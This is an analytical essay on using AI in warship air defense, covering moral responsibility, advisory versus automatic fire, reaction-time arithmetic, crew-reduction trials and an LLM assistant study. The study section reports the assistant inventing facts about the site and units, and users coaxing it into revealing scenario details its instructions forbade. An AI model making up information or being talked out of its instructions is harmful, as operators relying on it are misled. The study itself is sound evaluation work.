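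Like the comparison with a wingman, this one fails when a software update changes the AI. Wood also worries about handlers becoming too fond of their machines, and repeats a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A captain could follow Wood's advice about training without giving the AI any authority to fire. Wood and Shneiderman disagree about what to call the machine, but both want a human to be clearly responsible for what it does.

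### Who bears the moral burden of killing

Alexander (2025), a US Navy lieutenant commander, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that people who deploy an autonomous weapon may suffer moral injury even when the weapon made the decision. Moral injury is damage to the conscience of someone who has done, witnessed or failed to prevent something they believe is wrong. Alexander therefore doubts that autonomous weapons will spare people the burden of killing, as some writers expect.

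Alexander starts from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and an object pursuing a goal together form a new actor. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, and Latour credits both the chimp and the stick with reaching it. Alexander observes that a Marine feels responsible for a bullet even after it has left the rifle and nobody can control it. People also grow attached to machines they work with. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, and some held funeral-like ceremonies for robots that were destroyed.

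He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Most people would expect the driver to feel terrible and would think something was wrong with him if he didn't. Similarly, a tactical action officer (TAO) whose ship automatically shot down an airliner would probably feel responsible for the deaths.

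Someone who wants the AI only to advise can also argue that if officers will feel responsible for the deaths anyway, they should be the ones who decide. Alexander doesn't make this argument. He calls his article a theoretical exploration and says it need not slow the development or use of autonomous weapons. He asks for more ethics training and research, and wants chaplains and mental-health specialists included in policy discussions. He comes closest to the argument when he quotes the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that losing control over a lethal decision may itself cause moral injury.

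Each step of this argument can be disputed. Alexander admits that Latour's idea is open to challenge. His best evidence comes from drone crews, including a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in rates of mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. But drone crews choose to fire, often after watching their targets in high definition, while an air-defense sailor mostly sees symbols on a display.

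The argument also may not favor advice over control. An officer who approved a bad recommendation and killed 200 passengers might suffer more than one whose ship fired automatically. An officer who hesitated and lost shipmates would have failed to prevent something terrible, which also fits the definition. Alexander gives good reason to doubt that autonomy would spare the crew, but he doesn't show whether the officer or the AI should decide.

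In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler has the opposite fear, that leaders will feel too little. He starts from the idea of dirty hands, that killing someone can be justified and still leave a moral burden. Awareness of that burden makes commanders hesitate, which restrains violence. AI breaks the decision into pieces, such as a classification, a confidence score and a recommendation, and everyone who handles a piece can think of themselves as a technician. The result is what Filler calls a "moral car wash," in which the leader at the end can feel that the system authorized the killing.

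Filler argues that a human must still answer for the decision even if the system keeps a detailed log of how it reached its conclusion. He treats the log as evidence for holding a commander to account. He compares the commander to a captain whose ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep in her cabin. The Navy relieves her anyway, because being in command makes her responsible.

Filler and Alexander could both be right about different people. The sailor at the console may feel awful while someone far up the chain of command feels very little. Filler warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let those below them take the blame.

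Filler's argument depends on the doubtful premise that moral discomfort makes people kill less. Officers also feel fear and anger, and some advocates of autonomy argue that a machine without either would follow the laws of war more consistently. Filler replies that a machine can be consistent and wrong. Software trained in cities might consistently flag some ordinary rural behavior as hostile.

He only partly agrees with people who would limit AI to advice. He accepts that a commander may authorize a system to engage certain kinds of targets within set limits, and he thinks that refusing an AI that would have saved civilians can also leave a commander with dirty hands. He would put most human control before the weapon is active, through testing, legal review and operating limits, and he has little faith in a last-second override. His main concern is that commanders will become passive, which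 can happen just as easily with an AI that only advises. He considers AI that gives advice a more immediate danger than AI that fires weapons.

### Advice can steer a decision

That danger is the main objection to this position. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano of INSS describe five levels of autonomy. In their account, human judgment already starts to narrow at the second level, where the AI only ranks options and suggests courses of action, because the ranking shapes how people see the situation before they deliberate.

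In the invented watch described earlier, the assistant followed 140 tracks. If it had drawn the sailor's attention to five of them and left the sailor to decide what to do about those, it would in effect have decided that the other 135 could wait. It could also describe the same aircraft as "silent and heading for the ship" or "slow, and probably a cargo plane", and the phrase at the top of the display might determine what the sailor tells the TAO. If the crew then relies on the same system to learn whether it was right, they may never discover an error. INSS describes this as a feedback loop, in which people infer outcomes from the data behind the original decision.

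Babick calls the human in the loop the real safeguard, but the British Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* points out that the phrase is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which loop. A TAO can be in the loop for firing but have no part in choosing which tracks reach the display.

Supporters of an AI that only advises can accept that advice influences decisions and still argue that this is not as bad as control. Human subordinates influence their officers' decisions all the time. On the carrier off Virginia, a junior watchstander passed on a misleading label, but the TAO caught the mistake in time. If the same label had triggered a weapon directly, nobody would have had the chance to catch the mistake.

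They can also change how the assistant presents its advice. The display could show the evidence for and against a recommendation side by side, and let the sailor call up everything the assistant filtered out. Annett and Giordano propose decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates. The sailor could also label a doubtful track before seeing the AI's label, then look again if the two differed. In one experiment that Hughes and Habli reviewed, people followed a similar order. They estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate, and then adjusted the price.

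This would use up some of the labor the assistant was supposed to save, but the effort may also be worth it because a sailor who has to keep making judgments has more reason to stay alert than one who only watches the AI make them. People tend to get bored and distracted when they supervise a largely autonomous system for long periods, according to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*.

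All of these safeguards take time. With only a few seconds left, a sailor can't compare two explanations or check what the assistant left out, and requiring the sailor to press a button may only delay what the machine would have done by itself. The 2019 U.S. Naval Institute article calls fully entrusting life-or-death decisions to AI perilous, but probably justifiable when a human operator can't be expected to take in the same information and react in time.

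## The case for letting the machine fire under preset rules

Some naval officers think human approval is the weak point in a ship's defense against fast missiles. They would have the captain approve the firing conditions in advance and let the combat system fire by itself when a target meets them, as Aegis already can in its Auto-Special setting. Their main argument is that a crew would have very little time to respond.

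### How many seconds a person gets

A missile flying just above the sea stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is quite close. The radar can first detect it at a distance, in kilometers, of about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in meters. The factor would be 3.57 if radar waves traveled in straight lines, but the atmosphere bends them slightly around the Earth.

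With the antenna at 20 meters and the missile at 5 meters, the formula gives about 28 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 800 meters a second, it takes 35 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The table assumes that they want to stop the missile 4 kilometers out, so that the ship's gun can still fire if the interceptor misses. It also assumes that the interceptor averages 500 meters a second on such a short flight. The times for tracking and launching are rough guesses, because the real ones are secret.

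| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to impact | 92 s | 35 s |
| Missile's last 4 km, kept for the gun | −13 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −8 s | −8 s |
| Radar confirms the track and software labels it | −6 s | −6 s |
| System pairs a weapon and launches it | −4 s | −4 s |
| Left for people | 61 s | 12 s |

A minute is enough for a practiced crew like Galluch's, but twelve seconds is much harder. In that time the sailor must notice the track, believe it and tell the tactical action officer (TAO), who must check for friendly aircraft and give the order. If four such missiles appear together and the TAO approves each shot separately, each decision gets three seconds. The TAO could approve all four with one order, but would then judge the group without examining each track.

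Even if the computer fires at once, the crew would not have time to see whether the first interceptor hit the faster missile before firing another. Judging the result might take five seconds, launching again four, and the second flight eight. The missile covers almost 14 kilometers in those 17 seconds, so the first interception would have to happen about 18 kilometers from the ship. The missile reaches that point less than 13 seconds after it appears, which is too soon for an interceptor to meet it there, so the ship would have to fire two interceptors together.

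Seeing the missile sooner would help more than deciding faster. Raising the ship's antenna to 30 meters adds only about five seconds against the faster missile, but a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters has a horizon of about 235 kilometers, which the same missile needs almost five minutes to cross. Someone who wants to keep human approval can therefore argue for trying more airborne radar first. But the ship would need an aircraft overhead at all hours and a data link that survives jamming.

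### Doubts about time and human judgment

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) disputes US policy's assumptions that people will have time to decide and that they will decide better than a machine. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, wrote the paper at the Naval War College. She criticizes the Pentagon's insistence, in Directive 3000.09, on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

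Montgomery opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze* near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission and has disabled the missile launchers with a key, which she describes as standard practice in peacetime. When general quarters sounds, the enemy missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship's interceptors launch too late. At three times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 5 kilometers in five seconds, so the missiles had probably been above the horizon for some time. Montgomery doesn't say whether slow detection or slow approval used up that time, and preset rules would have helped only with slow approval.

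Her interviews are better evidence of how crews think. Operators from Aegis ships told her that a human, normally the captain, should always decide whether to fire. They also distrusted the system, partly because they did not understand how its rules interacted and partly because weather and coastlines can make a radar show contacts that don't exist. They would let the system fire by itself only if the ship were in mortal danger.

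That exception would be hard to use against a supersonic missile. A crew that waits until it is sure of the danger has used much of its 12 seconds, and may still have to change the setting and turn the key. Montgomery therefore wants commanders to work out and rehearse what would trigger the change long before they need to make it.

Montgomery also doubts that people judge well under pressure. She cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A crew already exchanging fire with small boats may therefore be too quick to see an aircraft as an attacker, and she thinks this helped mislead the crew of the *Vincennes*. But the officers who write preset rules use the same mental shortcuts, so their rules may suit the last attack everyone remembers better than the next one. They do have weeks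 to notice this and colleagues who can challenge them.

Montgomery finds the choice hardest in what she calls the gray zone between peace and war. The speed of missiles there is a reason to trust the machine, but the risk of killing civilians or starting a war favors leaving the decision to a person. She does not resolve this conflict, but suggests using AI first to find, track and assess targets, so that crews have grounds for trusting it before it engages any.

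Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021), in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, make a milder version of the argument. Both are retired US Navy captains, and they think war often moves too fast for people to decide correctly. They quote Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defense said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but that under attack at machine speeds "we want to have a machine that can protect us."

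Yet Galdorisi and Tangredi want an operator in the loop before an uncrewed system fires, and they want AI to give commanders options without making the decision. Their examples are a patrol drone searching the ocean and a strike on a terrorist whom operators have been watching. Both allow far more time than an incoming missile does, so neither shows what an operator could do in a 35-second engagement.

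### What crews did in the Red Sea

In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen backed by Iran, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told Fabey that the fighting became the US Navy's most intense at sea since the Second World War (*In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats, and misinformation campaign*). Defense One (2025) reported 170 attacks on US warships over 15 months.

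The best public evidence on decision times comes from a February 2024 broadcast of the CBS program *60 Minutes*, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, said his crew could see an anti-ship ballistic missile one to two minutes before it arrived, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. The missiles flew at about five times the speed of sound, so they were roughly 80 to 160 kilometers away when the crew first saw them. Radar could detect them much farther away than a missile skimming the waves because they flew high.

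People evidently can decide that fast. Four US ships had shot down more than a dozen of these ballistic missiles by then, according to an accompanying CBS News article. Smith credited his crew's readiness. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of another destroyer, USS *Carney*, had only seconds to detect a missile and choose how to engage it.

These accounts do not reveal which Aegis settings the crews used. Smith's description of his own decision suggests that a person was in the loop for at least some ballistic missiles, but it doesn't rule out preset rules for other threats or for a larger attack. Supporters of preset fire can also point out that crews who succeed with 9 to 15 seconds have almost no time to spare, and that the Houthis did not launch the kind of mass attack that a major navy could.

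In the closest call in the broadcast, a cruise missile got within about a mile of a different US destroyer before the crew shot it down with the ship's last-resort gun. At 300 meters a second, a missile one mile away is a little over five seconds from impact, which leaves almost no time to deliberate. The broadcast didn't explain how the missile got so close or whether the gun was firing automatically.

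Much of the useful human work came before the attacks. Miguez said on *60 Minutes* that his force would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then face a missile attack five or ten minutes later. They worked out that the drones were helping the Houthis aim. A crew that knows this gets minutes of warning from an aircraft that poses little danger by itself. Defense One reports that sailors aboard USS *Stockdale* used analysis from a naval base at least three times in the six to nine hours before an attack to adjust the ship's radar and tactics.

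The fighting in the Red Sea also showed a problem with simple rules. The Navy sometimes used missiles that cost as much as $4 million to destroy drones worth about $10,000. A captain might decide to save the missiles and use the gun against a slow drone. If a preset rule fired a missile at every approaching drone, an enemy could empty the launchers with cheap drones, then send the real attack.

### Why navies accept automatic guns

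The gun in that last-ditch defense was a close-in weapon system (CIWS, pronounced "sea-whiz"). The American version, Phalanx, entered service in 1980. It has its own radars and a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun, and in automatic mode it can search for a target, assess whether it is a threat, track it and fire without human action. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the Chinese Type 730 work similarly.

These guns check for very few things. Phalanx checks whether an object is fast enough and heading toward the ship. It cannot check whether the object is friendly, but few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at nearly the speed of sound, a few meters above the water. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometers, so the crew can usually know about everything within it, such as their own helicopter or a visiting boat.

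An operator can also stop the gun, but a missile crosses 1.5 kilometers in five seconds, which leaves little time to judge whether the gun has picked the right target. The operator mostly controls the gun by putting it in automatic mode when an attack is likely and keeping it out of that mode while a helicopter is landing.

Even this acceptance depends on where the weapon is used. The US Army uses a gun derived from Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar shells on land. The gun can fire without human approval, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023) report in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that the Army requires a person to authorize each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Friendly aircraft are more likely to be near a base than within a mile of a ship at sea.

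The precedent also extends beyond guns. According to Montgomery, the United States told a United Nations expert group in 2018 that automatic targeting can be better than manual control because it is faster and more accurate, and gave existing air-defense systems as examples.

### Whether the precedent covers a learned model

Navies have accepted machines that fire by themselves for over 40 years, but a learned model would probably be doing a different job, so that history doesn't show that a better machine should worry them less. Phalanx measures an object's motion, whereas a navy would want a learned model to identify the object and perhaps infer its intent, which people find difficult even with plenty of time.

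It would also have to judge targets over a much larger area. A missile with a range of 150 kilometers covers a circle 10,000 times as large as the one Phalanx covers. Airliners and other countries' patrol aircraft fly through that circle, and no crew can account for everything in it.

Yet a learned model is most useful for ambiguous contacts, which simple rules fail to recognize, and these often leave the crew time to decide. With an unknown aircraft eight minutes away, a crew can call it on the radio, ask another ship and look up the civil flight schedule. The argument that people are too slow is strongest for the sea-skimming missile, which a simple rule can already recognize.

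These cases can overlap, though. A destroyer in a narrow strait may be 30 kilometers from an airport that both airliners and fighters use. In a large attack, missiles may arrive mixed with decoys, and friendly drones may be flying among enemy ones. A crew could face contacts that are both ambiguous and seconds away. A learned model might do better there than a fixed rule or a frightened person, but a navy would need evidence from those conditions, which years of successful close-in gunnery don't provide.

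How long the permission lasts matters as much as how accurate the model is. Suppose a model wrongly fires on one harmless contact in a million, and its ship meets 2,000 contacts a day. If the captain lets it fire throughout a 180-day deployment, the ship will meet 360,000 contacts, and the chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 30 percent. If the captain lets it fire for only ten hours, during an attack, the chance falls to about one in 1,200. The error rate could be far higher in battle than in tests, but a shorter permission would still reduce the risk.

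Even fixed rules can surprise the people who approve them. Montgomery cites a 1987 article by John Gersh, an engineer who worked on naval combat systems, which explains that one rule's output can become another rule's input. For instance, one rule might label a track hostile, and another might permit fire on hostile tracks. A reply to that article put the possible number of rules at 75, which would make 2,775 possible pairs, not counting groups of three.

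A learned classifier would make this worse. Suppose a captain approves a rule that fires on hostile tracks below 100 meters, and a software update then changes which tracks the classifier labels hostile. The rule's wording stays the same, but it now permits different shots. One safeguard would be to keep the speed, height and direction limits as fixed rules and use the model only to block shots those rules would allow. The model could then never add a target that the captain's limits exclude. It could still block fire on a real missile, so the crew would have to test for that too.

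### When the machine directs the sailor

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke think the AI may come to direct the sailor, although supporters of pairing usually picture the sailor in charge and the AI helping. Scharre has used the centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body, as an image for people directing machines. Sparrow and Henschke propose the minotaur, with its bull's head on a human body, for people whom a machine directs.

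Sparrow and Henschke point out that software has become good at choosing and planning, while robots still struggle to handle objects in cluttered places. Companies have therefore often automated supervision before manual work. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses and locates the items, and people fetch them. On a warship, Sparrow and Henschke expect people to keep loading weapons and servicing engines for the foreseeable future, but they think existing or near-future AI could handle air defense and decide which targets matter most.

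This change can happen without anyone ordering it. People tend to defer to a system that is usually right, and an AI may have information from many sensors that the sailor can't see, so overruling it begins to look reckless. Sparrow and Henschke expect that people will eventually treat its advice as an order, and they suspect that Phalanx crews may already work this way. If the operator almost never overrides the gun, they say, the team is a minotaur even with a human formally in the loop. They offer no data on how often Phalanx operators intervene.

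They are less opposed to this than their monster metaphor suggests. They say a machine that identifies targets quickly might prevent friendly fire and save the crew, and they doubt that people responsible for winning wars should resist it. They take seriously the objection that a machine can't respect the people it sends into danger, but point out that human commanders also order people to their deaths. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke return to the subject in a later podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, where Sparrow insists that people must make the morally difficult decisions even if machines carry them out.

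Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that whether the machine is in charge also depends on which crew member one considers. A console operator who carries out the AI's recommendations all night may effectively be working for it, but the captain who wrote its limits and can switch it off still commands both. Preset rules protect the captain's control much better than the operator's.

### Authority before the fight and a veto during it

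A human can control automatic fire by authorizing it before the fight or by vetoing a shot during it. People often call both "human control", but the two methods require very different things of a sailor.

Before the fight, a crew can take hours over each limit in the rules. A watchstander can add facts the software may lack, such as a fishing fleet that moves through the area at dawn or an airport that has just reopened. After the captain activates the rules, the watchstander's main job is to notice when the situation no longer fits them. If a friendly helicopter is returning early by an unexpected route, the watchstander must get the TAO to suspend the rules before it arrives.

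A veto during the fight is useful mainly if the sailor knows something the machine doesn't, such as that the track is a friendly helicopter. A vague feeling that the track looks odd is much less useful with 12 seconds left, because the sailor has no time to investigate it.

The value of a hurried veto also depends on what share of the machine's attempted shots are wrong. Suppose the sailor stops half of the wrong shots but also 2 percent of the correct ones. In a battle where 99 shots in 100 are correct, the sailor will stop about four correct shots for every wrong one. In peacetime, if nine in ten attempted shots are wrong, the same sailor will stop more than 200 wrong shots for every correct one. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a captain should want a person's approval on a quiet patrol and might reasonably give it up under a missile attack.

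As a compromise, a ship could launch a long-range interceptor automatically and let the crew decide during its flight whether to abort, since Galluch's team was able to destroy its own simulated missile in flight. An interceptor flying 40 kilometers at an average of 1,000 meters a second would give the crew another 40 seconds, though against the low supersonic missile the gain is only about eight seconds. But Montgomery warns that an accidental launch near China could look like an attack, and destroying the missile a few seconds later might not correct that impression.

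Preset rules can also make a crisis harder to stop when both sides rely on them. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes Chinese strategists' interest in building AI into command systems so that their forces can act before an opponent organizes a response. She warns that fast systems on each side could react to one another in ways neither anticipated, and argues that militaries must deliberately control their speed. A destroyer's crew can give an opponent less to react to by limiting its own rules to objects about to hit the ship.

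## Can one sailor with an AI do the work of a watch team?

An AI assistant, whether it advises or fires weapons, can reduce the number of sailors needed only if it removes more work than it creates. Someone has to read its output, check it and keep its hardware running. The US Navy has spent thirty years trying to run ships with fewer people by adding automation. Most of that automation was much simpler than a learned model, but the difficulties often came from the work still left to people, which a better model would not necessarily remove.

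### Ships meant for small crews

In the mid-1990s the Navy chose the cruiser USS *Yorktown* to test its Smart Ship program and fitted it with commercial computers to help run the bridge, the engines and damage control. The Navy judged that the new equipment and looser watch routines made nearly 50 jobs unnecessary in a crew of several hundred. In September 1997 a sailor entered a zero in a database, the software tried to divide by it, and the network crashed. The ship lost propulsion for nearly three hours.

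The Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, was a bolder attempt to cut crew size. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, plus specialists for each mission, and raised the core to 50 before the first of the class, USS *Freedom*, deployed to Singapore in 2013. The next year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the crew still averaged only about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight. It also found that the ship relied heavily on contractors for maintenance. Sailors had to arrive already trained because so small a crew had no room for beginners. In 2016, after a run of engineering breakdowns, some caused by crew error, the Navy ordered the ships' engineers to retrain and moved to crews of about 70, including mission specialists.

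The Zumwalt class began as a design called DD 21. The Navy wanted to run it with 95 people instead of 350, according to *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003). The three destroyers it eventually built each need about 147, plus an aviation detachment of 28. An Arleigh Burke destroyer has a crew of about 300, so automation did reduce the crew substantially, though by less than planned.

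The Navy also cut crews on older ships between 2003 and 2012. In 2017, GAO found that maintenance backlogs and running costs had risen on most of the affected classes, and that the Navy's figures for a sailor's working week were too low. A 2014 Navy study had found sailors on duty 108 hours a week, when the schedule allowed for 80.

Martinovic (2022), in *Comparison of the Watchstanding, Training, and Maintenance Processes*, connects such workloads with two fatal collisions in 2017. The officer in charge on the bridge of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* had started her day 22 hours before the ship hit a merchant vessel, and had rested for about an hour. A GAO official who later visited two ships based in Japan heard of 100-hour weeks. Neither *Fitzgerald* nor USS *John S. McCain*, the destroyer in the other collision, was designed for a small crew, so the collisions are weak evidence about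 automation, but they show that an ordinary crew may have little slack even before anyone reduces its size.

Part of the problem is that standing watch is only one of a sailor's jobs. Suppose 100 sailors share 3,000 hours a week of maintenance, cleaning and drills, or 30 hours each. If software takes over the watch stations of 20 of them and the Navy sends those 20 ashore, the other 80 must do 37.5 hours each. Their workload rises by 7.5 hours a week even if the software does its job perfectly.

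### Four people doing the work of eight

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research program. Its researchers studied how a captain and a tactical action officer (TAO) work out what an aircraft is doing near a crowded coast, and built a prototype decision aid for the two of them. One display set the evidence that a contact was a threat beside the evidence that it wasn't. In simulator trials, experienced officers seemed to keep better track of the important contacts with the aid, and needed to ask each other for less data. But TADMUS aimed to help a team make decisions, and both officers' roles remained.

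The Multi-Modal Watch Station was a prototype console, built partly because DD 21 was going to have such a small crew. Its designers counted finding the right window on a screen, or remembering a job that a radio call had interrupted, as work alongside the military tasks, because it also takes up a sailor's attention. They intended the software to help with both kinds of work.

The Navy then ran the closest thing there is to a direct test of a smaller watch, described in *Complementary Methods of Modeling Team Performance* (Freeman, Pharmer and colleagues, 2002). Eight Aegis air-defense teams of eight people worked through a simulated scenario on their usual equipment, aboard their own ships in port. Six teams of four worked through the same scenario on the new consoles in a laboratory in Virginia. The first hour was fairly easy. The second had more aircraft, and they were more threatening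 and harder to identify. Evaluators scored the teams' speed and accuracy on 25 of the aircraft, and also measured workload and how well people understood the situation.

The small teams did as well as the large ones or better on all of these. Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer, in *Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model*, give some of the numbers. The four-person teams had only two hours of training on the consoles, yet they began reporting new tracks 30 percent sooner on average. Workload per person mostly fell as well, even with half the people. (In one part of their paper the cut is from nine people to five.)

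| Who rated the workload | Change in the easier hour | Change in the harder hour |
|---|---|---|
| Team members, about themselves | −17% | −7% |
| Team leaders, about their members | −10% | +4% |
| Expert observers | −36% | −28% |

This is good evidence that software can shrink a watch team, and a modern assistant should do better, since the technology tested is more than twenty years old. But on every measure in the table, the saving was smaller in the harder hour. Team members rated their workload 11 percent higher in the harder hour than in the easier one on the old equipment, and 23 percent higher on the new. The software had probably taken over the routine work that fills a quiet hour and left people with the ambiguous tracks. A captain who tested a small team on a quiet night would therefore overestimate how well it would manage in a fight.

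Workload ratings can't strictly be added up, but a rough calculation shows how far the four-person team is from a single sailor. If each member of the old eight-person team carried a load of 1, the team carried 8. By the team members' ratings, the load per person over the full two hours was 12 percent lower on the new consoles, so four people carried about 3.5 between them. A single sailor who took on all of that would have 3.5 times the load of a sailor on the old team. The figure is 2.7 times using the observers' ratings and 3.9 times using the team leaders'. To bring the single sailor's load down to that of a sailor on the old team, the AI would have to remove roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the work that the new consoles left.

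There are also several reasons to be cautious about the result. Nobody tested four people on the old equipment or eight on the new, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the consoles and how much from having fewer people to coordinate. One group was on a ship and the other in a laboratory. Two hours is too short for fatigue to build up or for anyone to need relief.

The new consoles identified contacts automatically, but operators were still supposed to verify each label in their heads. The most important reservation is that Brockett and colleagues treated the time this took as negligible when they modeled the new team. That may be fair when the labels come from a fixed rule that everyone understands. If they come from a learned model whose mistakes are hard to predict, checking them could be a large part of the sailor's job, and a team sized on the assumption that checking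 takes no time would be too small.

Freeman and colleagues also used a computer model to test other team sizes. Smaller teams worked faster, provided they had at least five people and the tasks were shared out well. Four people could match eight only if each also became more capable, through training or better software. Removing the overlap between people's jobs, so that nobody could step in for anyone else, lowered performance very little. But the model scored teams mainly on speed and how evenly the load was spread. Neither score rises when a second person notices a mistake, so the model could hardly have shown the benefit of keeping that person.

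### Britain's Intelligent Ship

Companies supplied ten AI software agents for the second phase of the Intelligent Ship project, run by Britain's defense research laboratory, Dstl, which added one more from another program. The phase ended in March 2022. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes agents that covered much of a warship's work. One turned written naval orders into data that the other agents could use. Rolls-Royce's Artificial Chief Engineer managed power and propulsion, and could be told to favor quiet running or fuel economy. Red Mirror predicted what an enemy would do next. SYCOIEA judged which tracks were threats and recommended responses, which a person could accept or veto. IBIS worked out which repairs to do first after damage.

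A handful of military advisers played the captain, two warfare officers, the officer on the bridge and the chief engineer, each with one to three agents. Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that the agents replaced the supervisors and operators who would normally work under those officers. The project is unusually relevant here because the people playing the officers had to deal with software directly, without those subordinates in between.

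In a simulated blockade of the English Channel, the final evaluation compared agents that exchanged information directly with agents whose information the officers had to pass along themselves. When the agents were connected, the officers felt less rushed, especially in air defense and damage control, and generally talked to each other less. But while planning the mission and sailing into the area, they seemed to understand the situation less well and trusted the system less.

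One explanation is that an officer who hasn't worked out a plan doesn't know it as well as one who has. Another is that the officers did the connected runs first, so they had more practice by the time they did the others. There were only five runs and a few officers, and Cooke and Tate treat the results as no more than indicative.

In the earlier trials, officers had to keep checking on the agents, which is work that is easy to overlook when planning a smaller watch. The agents often gave no sign that they had started a task, so the officers kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what it should. The developers built a dashboard to show this, but at the final evaluation the servers couldn't run it alongside the agents. A human subordinate would usually say whether they had no recommendation or were still working on one. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval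 C2*, add that awareness and trust suffered when an officer couldn't tell which was true of an agent.

Nobody compared the Intelligent Ship with a normal operations room. The researchers thought a comparison would be unfair, since officers have years of practice with present systems and had almost none with the new one. They are probably right, but without a comparison, the project can't show whether the smaller team was as good as the usual one. Tate and Cooke say the project deliberately left crew reductions aside and looked for the best way to use people and machines together. They expect smaller crews to become possible once such systems are more mature and better trusted.

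They also see two ways the savings could shrink. The agents need more and better sensors, which somebody has to maintain. And navies generally design systems so that people can take over by hand after a failure, but that may become impossible when the system is very complex or the people are no longer aboard. In the third phase, the researchers designed an air-defense team from scratch, starting from the tasks required and ignoring existing ranks. They proposed further software to divide the tasks and resolve disagreements between agents.

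### An assistant that took attention away from the threats

The most direct test of a language-model assistant gave a discouraging result. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Dstl and CAE, a simulator company. The participants were ten CAE employees without military experience, five men and five women, with an average age of 45.

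Each participant defended a simulated industrial site beside the water, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When something appeared on the map, they could send any of these to find out what it was, such as an attacker or a lost civilian. They then had to send the right unit to deal with it. In the low-demand version, five threats came up one after another in ten minutes. In the high-demand version there were fourteen, and several could be active at once. Everyone did each version with and without the assistant, in varying order.

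The assistant used three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 took about two minutes to draw up an overall plan, which went only to the other two models. Whenever the situation changed, the faster o1-mini suggested the next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered typed questions. The suggestions and answers appeared as text in a window beside the map, and people were free to ignore them.

| | Low demand, no AI | Low demand, AI | High demand, no AI | High demand, AI |
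|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Time to start investigating | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Time from then to resolution | 69 s | 90 s | 64 s | 51 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

Under high demand, people with the AI assistant investigated 67 percent of the threats, compared with 84 percent without it, or about two fewer out of fourteen. This was the only difference between having the assistant and not having it that was too large to put down to chance. People with the assistant resolved no more threats and were no faster. They also reported more time pressure.

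Eye-tracking data suggest why. People spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, and under high demand, the time they spent looking at the map fell from 386 seconds to 312. They got little in return for this attention, since they asked the assistant only about one real question per run on average.

The researchers thought most of the advice looked sensible, though they didn't score its accuracy. The assistant made some of it up. It told one person that the main entrance was on the north side, where there was water, and told another that more armed units were available when there was only one. It could also be coaxed into revealing what would happen next in the scenario, even after its instructions had forbidden this. People trusted it less when demand was high, rating their trust at 53 out of 100, compared with 70 when demand was low.

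These results don't establish that a sailor is better off without an AI. With ten participants, the study could detect only large effects. The participants were all beginners, learning the task and the assistant in the same 90-minute session. The task may have been too simple for them to need advice, and guarding a site is very different from defending a ship. The assistant didn't have the units' positions, so it couldn't work out which was nearest. Far more capable models have since replaced the three it used, and a current one would probably reply faster and make up less information.

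A better model wouldn't automatically fix the main problem, though, which was that people had to read text when they should have been watching a map. A spoken warning or a flashing symbol on the map might fix it. The experiment also compared one person with an AI to the same person alone. Finding out whether the pair can replace a team would require comparing them with two or three people sharing the job.

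### What the AI at sea in 2026 does

The sonar trial at the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in July 2026 comes closest to letting one person do the work of two. Lockheed Martin (2026) put its SensorMAX system on two Navy helicopters hunting for a submarine. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are buoys with underwater microphones, and the AI analyzed the sounds they picked up and helped the crew identify them. The company says a crew could manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before.

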